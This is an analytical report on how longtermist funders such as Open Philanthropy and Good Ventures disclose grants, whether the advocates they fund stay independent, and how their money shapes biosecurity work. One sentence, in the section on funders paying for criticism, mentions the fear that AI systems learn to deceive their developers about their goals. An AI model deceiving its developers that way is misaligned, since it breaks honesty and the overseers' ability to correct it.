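Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists its entities, including a 501(c)(4) called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and shows that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna hold two of the four seats on the company's board.

Donors also have reasons other than secrecy to use donor-advised funds. In a legal training presentation, Builders Vision, a philanthropic and investment organization, listed privacy, tax efficiency and administrative burden among the considerations. Grantees may benefit too, because an American charity normally has to show that it gets enough support from the public. If it can't, the tax authority may treat it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Coefficient tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as public support, but money from Good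 Ventures does not. A grantee can pass the test with money that one couple originally gave, so passing is poor evidence that it has many donors.

#### Lobbying and testimony

American lobbying reports must name any outside organization that both gives more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. A donor that only gives money can remain unnamed. If a grantee's project involves lobbying, Coefficient asks when and where the grantee will have to disclose the entity that funds it, or that entity's donors.

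Witnesses before House committees must disclose more, but the only funding they have to report is from governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a witness from outside government must report federal grants and contracts and foreign-government payments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. Witnesses must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in the subject. A researcher representing RAND at a hearing on AI would therefore have to list related federal contracts, but could leave out Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

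The rule covers payments to the witness and to any entity the witness represents. Witnesses state on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* whether they represent themselves or an organization, so think-tank researchers who appear for themselves may not have to report their employer's contracts. The committee should publish the disclosure at least 24 hours before the testimony where practicable, but it has until the day after. The Project on Government Oversight reviewed forms from three House committees in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* and concluded that the rule falls short even on foreign money.

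#### Britain and the European Union

The British lobbying register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a paying client. A think tank that sends its own researchers to see a minister doesn't have to register. Departments publish lists of ministers' outside meetings, which name the organization the minister met but not its donors.

The EU's rule is more useful for finding a dominant funder. Organizations generally have to register before meeting commissioners or other senior officials. A non-commercial group with a budget of €2 million would have to name a donor who gave €250,000, but not one who gave €150,000. An official could check the entry before a meeting to see whether the group depends heavily on one source. But if the money came through an intermediary, the entry might name only the intermediary.

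### The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which parliamentarians set up in 2017, aims to focus more of Westminster's attention on people not yet born. Its organizers were more open than the charge of secrecy suggests, since they named their funders in reports and on web pages, but most of this material was for supporters and donors.

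The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University announced that it would provide the secretariat for the APPG for Future Generations. It said it wanted to "directly challenge political short-termism" and encourage discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk". The secretariat later moved to the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, according to the group's *About the Secretariat*.

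Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations from 2019 to early 2021, reviewed its history in December 2025 (*APPG for Future Generations past impact review*). He started with about £30,000. Membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, but funding remained short. The secretariat spent £63,500 in the 13 months to June 2021, enough for about 1.7 full-time staff, according to the group's own report for that period. In early 2024 the only person then running the secretariat had to leave because of a family emergency, there was no money for a replacement, and the group lost its registration that March. It began holding events again in November 2025.

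#### Who paid for the secretariat

The group's impact report for March 2019 to May 2020 names four funders: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* reports that by June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. At the group's 2020–21 spending rate, $250,000 would cover about three years of its costs.

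The four named donors are not necessarily independent of one another. Jaan Tallinn has financed most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The public could also donate through Giving What We Can's web page *Secretariat to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. Hilton understands that Giving What We Can later redirected some of these donations to its own Risks and Resilience Fund, partly because the parliamentary group had ceased to exist for a time.

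Parliamentarians had good reason to want to know who ran and funded the secretariat, because its staff affected what the group discussed. Hilton writes that the group's sessions followed members' interests but also matched his own, which were long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemic preparedness. When a colleague with a defence background took over in 2022, the group turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton thinks funders with effective altruist aims may for a while have paid for work that didn't match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly. This suggests that staff had more say over the subjects than donors did.

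The group campaigned for a Future Generations Bill and counted policy changes among its achievements, but described itself as "not a lobby group" because it supported parliamentarians of all parties. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, cited how the group had helped Lord Martin Rees, an astronomer and co-founder of CSER, successfully call for a new parliamentary inquiry. According to Hilton, the result was a House of Lords select committee on risk management. Looking back in 2025, he judged that Britain's handling of extreme risks had improved incrementally.

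#### What the official register can show

The UK Parliament's *Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* is the official source on these groups, and by its own account a new edition usually comes out about every six weeks. The 2018 edition lists Future Generations among more than 400 subject groups. Disclosure depends on whether a group's entry names the donors who fund its secretariat or only the organization that provides it.

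Some entries name both the secretariat and its funders. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2025), which tracks edits to the register, reproduces the entry for the group on anti-corruption and responsible tax. According to the entry, the Joffe Trust and the Montpelier Foundation pay the Foreign Policy Centre to act as secretariat, a benefit valued at between £184,501 and £186,000. The manufacturing group's entry names 19 funders that pay the think tank Policy Connect to run its secretariat.

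An entry in this style for the Future Generations group would have named the funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Naming only CSER or the Centre for Policy Foresight would have shown who did the work but not who paid for it.

Newer forms require parliamentarians to check the funding themselves. Policy Connect also runs the All-Party Parliamentary Sustainable Resource Group. Policy Connect's *Income and Expenditure Statement* (2026) for the group records £21,105.90 of secretariat services from Policy Connect, and no other income, in the year to October 2025. A companion form, Policy Connect's *APSRG due diligence* (2026), requires the person signing to confirm that they know who pays the secretariat and how its host is funded. According to the form, around 100 organizations support Policy Connect, which lists them all on its website with the size of their contributions in bands. At least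 one parliamentarian should therefore know about the funding, although a member who only attends a meeting may not.

#### One grant, from donor to policy paper

In June 2021 the Future Generations group published a paper on food security. Hilton wrote it with Sahil Shah, a food security researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for the secretariat helped to pay for the office that produced the paper, though the grant was not specifically for that work. A member of the public could follow the money through these steps:

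1. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations, and Tallinn publishes yearly summaries of his giving. A reader can find the recipient, the sum and usually the original donor.
2. A parliamentary group is an informal body, so some other organization normally receives the money for it. A search of American tax returns under the group's name could easily find nothing, especially if the return gave only a region for foreign grants.
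3. The group's website identifies the Centre for Policy Foresight as the secretariat, and the 2019–20 impact report names the four funders.
4. The parliamentary register shows that the group exists and should record valuable outside help.
5. The description of the paper on APPG for Future Generations' *Our research* gives Hilton's affiliation with CSER and his role in the secretariat. It links Shah to Jahn Research and ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. It names no funder.

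The paper is fairly easy to find from Tallinn's grants, but a peer who started with the paper's description would see a Cambridge research centre and two food organizations, and would need to know about the Survival and Flourishing Fund to think of searching for it. A sentence about the funding under the authors' names would have solved this.

### Open Philanthropy's decision to explain less

Before September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published a detailed account of each grant, including its reasons for making the grant (Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*). That month its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that it had stopped doing so by default. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) also said it would use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested that Open Philanthropy would share nearly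 everything.

His first reason was the time that public explanations took. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy had taken him more than 70 hours, plus time from many other people, and still gave only a broad outline. Because the full argument depended on long conversations with experts, general readers could rarely offer useful criticism. The staff had also begun to write separate documents for internal and public use, so they could no longer use a public explanation as a working document.

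Karnofsky's other reason was controversy. Information about grantees' plans, particularly in policy, could help their opponents anticipate what they would do, and publicity could lead to harassment or misinterpretation. In rare cases, he wrote, even a grant's date, amount and recipient could be sensitive, and Open Philanthropy would delay publishing them until it had decided how to communicate about the grant.

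The first reason is convincing for technical work. The public gains little from a long memo on a mathematics grant that only specialists can assess. The second is harder to accept for policy grants, because Open Philanthropy was reserving the most discretion for the work in which the public has the greatest interest. A grantee's opponents may include campaigners who would misuse the information, but also citizens who disagree with the policy and want to answer the case for it.

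The change affected the published reasoning behind grants more than the basic facts about them. Most grants still appeared in the database, each with a link to its programme. From 2012 to mid-2025, most also had a page with a short summary. Staff decided whether to publish a page for each grant and sometimes let the grantee suggest changes first, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. The database was never meant to include some grants that staff recommended to Good Ventures outside the organization's main subjects.

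Coefficient Giving now relies on database entries for each fund. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it promises to publish the "vast majority" of grants, typically within a few months, with rare exceptions to protect safety, privacy or a grantee's effectiveness in sensitive political or legal environments. The delay in listing the grant to Resolution may be ordinary under this policy.

Coefficient Giving describes the completeness of its grant record inconsistently. It tells grantees that it adds basic information about "all grants" by default, but its privacy policy refers only to "many grants". These statements could both be true, since a default allows exceptions. Outsiders would need a yearly count of the withheld grants and their total value to tell whether the exceptions are trivial. Coefficient could publish those two numbers without identifying anyone.

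### Whether these funders disclose more than most

Karnofsky claimed in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was more open than any other funder he knew of. This was plausible then for the reasoning behind grants, because few foundations published long explanations of their grants or notes from conversations with experts. It is less clearly true of Coefficient today, after a decade of publishing less. The claim was always weaker for basic grant data, since the law already makes private foundations list every grant. Coefficient's advantage there is that it publishes the data sooner and includes grants made through donor-advised funds.

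Some foundations publish more of the basic facts about their grants. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Transparency* describes a searchable database of all the British foundation's grants and offers a public download of those made between April 2006 and December 2023. Others, like Coefficient, keep some matters private. MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* commits the large American foundation to publishing timely information about its grants while keeping "zones of confidentiality for planning and deliberations".

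Longtermist funders also differ in how much they disclose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes detailed lists, while Longview keeps its reports on private funds confidential. It is therefore wrong to describe longtermist funders in general as either secretive or unusually open.

Independent ratings cover only some of this disclosure. Transparify, an international project, gave think tanks between zero and five stars for what their websites disclosed about donors and sums. The British project Who Funds You? similarly grades think tanks from A to E. These ratings can show whether an advocate names its funders, but neither project checks whether it mentions them in a briefing. Both also rate only think tanks, not the foundations that fund them. Nobody seems to have scored longtermist funders against other foundations on a common scale, so the claim that they disclose more than most still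 depends on comparisons like those above.

### Whether privacy protects recipients

The case for donor privacy has a strong history. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names. Privacy can matter just as much to recipients. A campaigner under a repressive government may be in danger if a foreign grant becomes public, and American groups now face federal officials who attack effective altruism by name. OpenAI has also subpoenaed some of its critics for information about their funders.

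These dangers justify exceptions, but some people face more danger than others. Exposure could ruin an ordinary member of a persecuted group. Moskovitz and Tallinn are already well known as donors, so naming them reveals little about them, and most of the risk falls on the grantee. A think tank in Washington or London that seeks meetings with ministers has also chosen a more public role than a campaigner in hiding.

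A grantee may still fear that officials will dismiss its work once they know who funded it. If the evidence is good, that would be unfair and bad for policy. But officials might have a legitimate use for the information, such as checking whether five groups giving the same advice share a donor. Advocates who withhold their funding source because it would change how officials weigh their advice are deciding for those officials how much the funding should matter.

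An adviser with a real security concern could disclose a funder to officials in confidence at the start of a meeting, though freedom of information laws may require officials to release what they learn. A charity could publish a sensitive grant after the danger had passed. Many grants are already in a public database, and an advocate could name those funders on the first page of a briefing without revealing anything new.

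## Whether advocates are independent of their donors

Several researchers who rely on longtermist money have said that they or their colleagues held back criticism for fear of losing it. There is much less evidence that a longtermist funder has punished anyone for an opinion. People who fear losing a grant may keep quiet even if the funder would have ignored their criticism. The known cases of withdrawn or refused funding show that a recipient can fail quickly without it, but they are weak evidence that the funder acted because of the recipient's opinions.

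An organization is independent of a donor if it can reach and publish conclusions the donor dislikes without risking its survival. This depends on what would happen if the two disagreed, so when a think tank has always agreed with its main donor, readers cannot tell from its publications whether it is independent.

### How a donor can affect what an advocate writes

A donor can affect an advocate's work in at least four ways:

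- Direct instruction: the donor tells the recipient what to conclude or what to leave out.
- Anticipatory self-censorship: the recipient guesses what the donor would dislike and avoids it, though nobody has asked.
- Selection: the donor funds people who already agree.
- Shared social ties: funders and recipients are friends, former colleagues or housemates, so they tend to share assumptions, and disagreeing has a personal cost.

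Recipients often say that no donor has ever told them what to write. Even if this is accurate, it rules out only direct instruction. Suppose a foundation that favours licences for AI developers pays 70% of a think tank's costs, and an analyst there drafts a paper arguing that licences would fail. The director, who has a grant renewal coming up, suggests that the analyst finish another project first. Nobody at the foundation hears about the paper. The director may not notice the motive, because there is nearly always a respectable reason to postpone a paper. And if the think tank hires people who share its outlook, it may never employ an analyst who would write such a paper.

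The same limit applies to the Horizon fellowship's statement that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off".

Social ties are easier to document than self-censorship. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. Although the ties remained, the disclosure let readers take them into account when judging the grant.

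### "Democratising Risk" and the fear of losing funding

The best-known account of self-censorship comes from Cremer and Kemp, two researchers who study existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that their field relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines strong longtermism with the beliefs that people should use technology to become something better than human and that morality requires maximizing total well-being.

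Their objections were mainly about method:

- Definitions: the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined existential catastrophe so that it included any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as a catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.
- Risk assessment: researchers tended to take hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm a response could do. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could be catastrophic if it hit critical infrastructure.
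- Expected value: researchers multiplied tiny, very uncertain probabilities by enormous numbers of possible future people. By this method, even the smallest reduction in existential risk can outweigh saving a billion lives today.
- Dangerous remedies: fear of extinction could help governments justify mass surveillance or emergency powers.

Cremer and Kemp recommended separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of why extinction would matter, and putting the field's policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

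Cremer and Kemp's paper was awkward for their employers. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. The paper lists these funding ties in a footnote and adds that Karnofsky's writing strongly echoed the approach the paper criticizes.

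Cremer (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers before publication, and that she and her co-author chose about half of the reviewers because they would probably disagree. By her account, some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. They warned in private that researchers who criticized central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

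Funders replied in the same online discussion. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about the experience and invited anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism to ask him for funding. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted that funders would be displeased "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said it was interested in paying for critiques.

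These replies are good evidence that the funders had not asked anyone to suppress the paper. They do less to remove the fear of retaliation, because a critic who is refused a grant usually can't tell whether the criticism was the reason. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog later pointed out that the organization declines most of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, so outsiders can't infer the reason for a refusal.

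Some of the hostility to the paper, including from reviewers of the draft, may have had nothing to do with money. Several commenters thought it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, especially the case for speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Others said it misrepresented Bostrom, who had presented worldwide surveillance as a possible response to a hypothetical situation and had discussed its dangers. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so it mattered how readers would take it. A later commenter noted that Émile Torres, who had publicly attacked prominent longtermists, had been an early co-author.

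Even so, the account is direct testimony from people inside the field, and it shows that researchers feared funders and urged others to act on that fear. Cremer also reported that many effective altruists had thanked her privately for saying what they would not dare to write. The paper still appeared, with both authors' names and institutions on the first page, but nobody can count the papers that other people abandoned.

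One commenter in the discussion argued that funders should not have to keep paying for consistently bad arguments, even if they should tolerate dissent. Others agreed in principle but doubted that a funder could separate the quality of research from its own disagreement with the conclusions. A grantmaker may sincerely reject good work because it looks weak under his own assumptions, and no promise from a funder can solve that problem.

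### "Doing EA Better" and control of the money

After FTX collapsed, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better* (2023), a criticism of more than 20,000 words. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future grants. They wrote that Open Philanthropy, and FTX before it, had an "almost hegemonic" role in funding many parts of the field.

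The post distinguished "shallow" criticism, such as proposing to raise an intervention's rating by 12%, from "deep" criticism, which questions basic methods or prominent people. It argued that effective altruists welcomed shallow criticism but made deep criticism risky. Its contributors accepted that funders were sincere in saying they valued different opinions, but still distrusted these assurances because they had seen few deep critics receive grants, had noticed that grantmakers had similar backgrounds, and had seen grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not "value-aligned" enough.

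The post gives the example of a contest that offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism. One entrant warned about the conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, but used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. The essay won no prize, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed within months. The example shows how self-censorship does harm, because a named author could have pressed the point in meetings and followed it up. It doesn't prove that the judges were protecting a donor, since an essay can give a correct warning and still be mediocre.

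*Doing EA Better* was published anonymously, so readers can't find out whether its contributors had lost grants or compare their record with that of other applicants. It also relied partly on the dispute over Cremer and Kemp's paper, so it isn't wholly separate evidence of the same problem.

The post proposed breaking up the large funding bodies within three years and making funding decisions collectively within five. Nick Whitaker replied that the effective altruist community does not own its donors' money. He argued that a foundation can take advice from some members of a movement without owing the movement a vote on its grants. He also thought that Open Philanthropy's staff would choose better than a panel drawn by lottery. If grantees banded together to demand control, he thought, they would drive donors away. He was more open to community input at EA Funds, which collected money from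 many donors.

Dustin Moskovitz joined the discussion and said he had seriously considered collective control, but could not see how to decide who belonged to the community. An open membership would be easy to pack with people who wanted the money. He mentioned an attempted takeover of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group.

Whitaker's argument is a strong reply to anyone who claims a right to Good Ventures' money, but it doesn't address dependence. Even if a donor has every right to withdraw a grant, the people who live on it can still fear losing it. Collective control might not help with that either, since a researcher whose grant depended on a vote of effective altruists would have reason to avoid offending them.

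### When funders withdraw or refuse

#### Good Ventures' exits in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of subjects within its existing programmes. It said these subjects accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any programme. It explained that it had expanded too fast and wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in and had time for. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

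The subjects included the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had relied on this money for much of its recent work on animals. One of its staff said, in answer to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, that another funder had agreed to support the insect research through 2026 but that other projects had no secure replacement funding.

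Moskovitz explained the decision at length in an online discussion. He wrote that grants used up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress, so he wanted to fund causes he felt sure about. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced. He also did not want to learn that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, accused Moskovitz of effectively blacklisting a whole community. Moskovitz agreed that he had used broad strokes, because he could not evaluate every person and project himself. When Habryka described a chilling effect on what people felt able to say, Moskovitz accepted the description, said he had not intended the effect and offered to try to reduce it.

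The episode shows that one couple could end funding for a subject even though their professional advisers still thought it worthwhile. It also comes closest of the cases to funding that depended on what recipients said or whom they hosted. But it is weak evidence about advice to governments on catastrophic risk, because most of the subjects known to have lost funding were in other areas, and Good Ventures kept all its main programmes.

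Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund research on AI moral status again, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Changing its mind after a year and a half does little harm to a large foundation, but a small research team may have broken up by then.

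#### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was an American advocacy group that opened in June 2023 and closed in 2025 when its money ran out. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models and to create an office that could block a model's release. In an appeal for donations, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to close within 30 days. Green-Lowe reported that the staff, never more than ten people, had held 406 meetings in Congress and persuaded three offices to accept edits to draft bills. Green-Lowe also said that the group's "traditional donors" would no longer fund it.

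Green-Lowe argued that the funders had misjudged the whole field by paying for too much research and too little advocacy, so that researchers produced good proposals that nobody turned into bills. He partly blamed the backgrounds of the funders' staff, estimating that AI safety grantmaking teams employed about four people with an academic outlook for every political advocate. He also complained that the funders seemed to have no formal criteria. He thought they had given too much weight to the loss of interest in the Center by one early leader, whose reasons he said were mostly private.

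The funders do not seem to have published their reasons. A former employee asked people familiar with the decisions, who said that the Center had hired too fast and put people in unsuitable jobs, and that two of its founding team had left early. They also said that funders worried about advocacy in general, because a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or use up legislators' patience before a better group reached them. Someone who worked in government relations suggested that funders were also responding to press coverage of the links between advocates and their donors, which had made federal policy work riskier for well-known donors.

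If the Center was badly run, its closure was ordinary grantmaking. If donors feared publicity, journalists' scrutiny of donor influence helped close a group that spoke openly about catastrophic risk. In either case, the donors need not have disliked the Center's conclusions, and the Center and its likely funders broadly agreed on how dangerous AI is. Green-Lowe's own explanation is that grantmakers with academic backgrounds select groups by their methods, favouring those that resemble universities.

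The closure proves that the Center was not financially independent. It had more than one source of money, including several grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it could not survive once a small group of funders lost confidence in it. Its status as a 501(c)(4) made this worse, because donors could not deduct their gifts and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot easily give to such groups.

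To show that funders punish opinions, a critic would need to compare groups with similar records and management but different conclusions, and find that the dissenting ones lost their grants more often. Nobody seems to have done this. Researchers could start with funders' internal notes on renewals, if funders would share them.

### Recipients who disagreed and funders who paid for criticism

Some people have publicly opposed their funders' views. The philosopher David Thorstad published papers arguing that the case for prioritizing existential risk was much weaker than its supporters believed. He wrote some of them while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. Cremer and Kemp also criticized the outlook of donors who had funded their institutes.

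Habryka went further and told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". He had already lost some of their funding, so he risked less than a current grantee would. But Moskovitz kept answering him in public, which few large donors would do.

Funders have also paid for criticism of their own beliefs. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that could change its mind about AI. A central fear in the field is that AI systems will, by default, learn to deceive their developers about their goals, and one winning essay argued that the chance of this was less than 1%. Another argued that financial market prices gave no sign that investors expected transformative AI within decades. Both essays challenged reasons for Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants.

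A prize is still a much smaller commitment than a salary. A researcher can win $50,000 for one dissenting essay and then need a job, perhaps with an employer the same funder supports. The funder also chooses which criticisms win.

Most of these dissenters are philosophers and researchers, who can often move to an ordinary university post. Advocates who brief officials have fewer alternatives. There seems to be no well-documented case of a policy group that relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its income, campaigned against a policy Open Philanthropy favoured and kept its grant. This could be because such groups are afraid to object, because Open Philanthropy funds groups it agrees with, or because it seldom takes a firm position on a particular bill.

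### Safeguards

An organization's reserves divided by its largest donor's annual giving is a rough measure of how exposed it is to losing that donor. It shows how many years the organization could carry on without cuts if the donor left. A think tank that spends $1 million a year and has $350,000 in reserve could last six months if the donor had supplied 70% of its income. If the donor had supplied 20%, it could last 21 months, which is long enough to look for another donor.

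An advocacy group can reduce its dependence on a donor by capping the share of its funding that the donor provides. GiveWell's 20% limit on money from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures is unusually strict. It sensibly counts the two as one source, since separate 20% caps would allow 40% in total. But GiveWell is well known and has many donors, and a young organization with only one willing funder would have to shrink to adopt such a rule.

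Multi-year unrestricted grants give recipients time and let them choose their own projects. Coefficient's grants to FAR.AI and BlueDot Impact each cover three years, though a long grant can still be tied to particular work. Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND for Jason Matheny to spend at his discretion was closer to unrestricted. In the first year of a three-year grant, a recipient can publish a paper its funder dislikes with little immediate risk. By the third year, it is applying for a renewal and may be as cautious as a group on annual grants. A funder could reduce this problem by deciding on renewals a year early and promising a final grant to any organization it drops.

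An endowment gives much stronger protection because the donor can't take the money back, but it is expensive. An organization that spends 4% of its endowment a year needs $25 million to support a $1 million budget. Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute is the main example in this field. It freed the institute from annual fundraising, but it also means that no outside funder can easily correct any poor decisions the institute makes.

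Moskovitz once proposed endowing other grantmakers so that they could make their own choices. His advisers told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever the grantmakers funded. Local critics had already blamed him after a group he supported in 2019 went on to back Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco prosecutor, though Moskovitz said he had not even voted for Boudin. When critics blame donors for everything their grantees do, donors have more reason to keep control.

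Editorial firewalls are rules that keep donors away from drafts and decisions about what to publish. The Guardian's series on farmed animals, which Open Philanthropy supported, carried a notice naming the funder and stating that the content was editorially independent. Such a firewall protects against direct instruction, and the notice lets readers take the funding into account. But the funder still chose the subject, and an editor who wants the series to continue after the grant ends may feel pressure to please the funder. Think tanks could adopt the same rule.

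Reformers have also proposed ways to protect people who speak up. Cremer asked for whistle-blower protection and dedicated funding for critical work. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. Cremer, commenting as CarlaZoeC, replied that he could easily have delegated the work earlier. Moskovitz has suggested an appeals board for complaints of retaliation. Open Philanthropy would have kept the formal power to decide, but would have had strong reasons to accept the board's findings. Such a board could examine records that applicants never see, so it would be one of the few ways to test whether a grant was refused as punishment.

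Intermediaries can help if they make their own decisions. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp (2023) announced that EA Funds would become somewhat more independent of Open Philanthropy, which would match donations from other people. Matching encouraged EA Funds to find new donors, but the matching money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Having other funders to turn to may protect critics better than any rule. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), which announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, noted that AI safety had few other grantmakers when the fund began in 2017, and that several now run large programmes, including for policy work. If four funders judge separately, and each has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal from a critic, the chance that all four reject it is about 6%. If all four follow the same adviser, the chance is still 50%.

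## Whether donor money skews the choice of risks

Longtermist donors favour catastrophic risks, and in biosecurity their money has drawn experts towards the worst cases. There is much less evidence that governments then gave less attention to ordinary outbreaks. Open Philanthropy's largest early biosecurity grant went to a think tank that planned to spend two-thirds of its time on general preparedness, and several policies that its grantees promote would also help in a natural epidemic. Donors and officials differ more over AI, which receives most of the donors' money but is not scored in Britain's official list of risks.

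### The argument

The charge has four steps:

1. Donors favour risks that could end civilization or permanently damage it.
2. Their money increases the attention that experts give to those risks.
3. Governments follow the experts' attention.
4. Likelier and more ordinary harms therefore get less attention than they should.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three alone. If total attention grows, ordinary harms can get a smaller share of attention without getting less of it overall. The phrase "than they should" also depends on a view about how much attention each risk deserves. If governments had been giving engineered pandemics too little attention, a shift towards them would be a correction.

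Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, made this charge against Open Philanthropy in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019. She wrote that biosecurity covers everything from natural disease to laboratory accidents, careless research and deliberate attacks, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these. Yet Open Philanthropy's grants were taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity. She feared that so much money for one kind of risk could permanently change how the field thinks and which policies it proposes, and that the money had arrived too fast for scholars to study its effects.

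Lentzos had doubted the threat of bioterrorism for years. In 2014 she argued that even experts find it hard to build a dangerous virus from scratch, and that terrorists have little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 she criticized Bill Gates for warning about terrorists when she thought governments' weapons programmes deserved more attention. So not all critics of the donors want the money to go to public health.

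### Biosecurity grants

Donors state their priorities openly. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at what is now Coefficient Giving, has put the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% in our lifetimes. Someone who believes that will worry more about an engineered pandemic than about seasonal flu. The programme began five years before COVID-19 and, according to Longterm Wiki, has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million.

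The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American think tank founded in 1998, is a good test of the second step because it existed long before it received this money. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains a grant of $16 million over three years. The center did not rank global catastrophic risks as highly as Open Philanthropy did, but it was willing to start an initiative on them and hear the funder's views on which projects to prioritize. The donor paid an established organization to do more of the work that the donor cared about, so this was more than a selection effect.

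The center planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to catastrophic risks and two-thirds to general health security and preparedness. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the center's budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million a year. Two-thirds of that is about $5.3 million, the center's entire previous budget, so if the center kept to the plan, it could take on the new work without spending less on general preparedness.

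Experienced staff are harder to add than money, so a senior researcher who takes up a new subject usually has to drop an old one. About $1.5 million a year of the grant was meant to free the center's staff from projects they considered less important. Open Philanthropy expected this to make the center more independent, because the center had relied heavily on government grants and contracts that limited what it could work on. But the new grant was about two-thirds of the expected budget, so the center now relied heavily on one donor instead.

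In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the center another $20.2 million over three years, partly for a programme that trains new biosecurity leaders. In 2023, it made a further three-year grant of $10 million.

The center kept working on natural disease. In October 2019 it ran an exercise about a new coronavirus that had spread from pigs to people, and in April 2020 its researchers published a plan for tracing the contacts of COVID-19 patients across the United States. These examples are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money had turned the center into a specialist in engineered pandemics, though they don't show how much work on natural disease it would have done without that money.

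The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, received grants from Open Philanthropy in October 2017 and July 2018. NTI says the grants were meant to improve biosecurity and support a Global Health Security Index. The index, which NTI produced with the Johns Hopkins center, scores countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. Most of it covers ordinary capacity, such as laboratories and health systems. It ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans. That ranking casts doubt on the index's accuracy but doesn't suggest a bias towards engineered threats.

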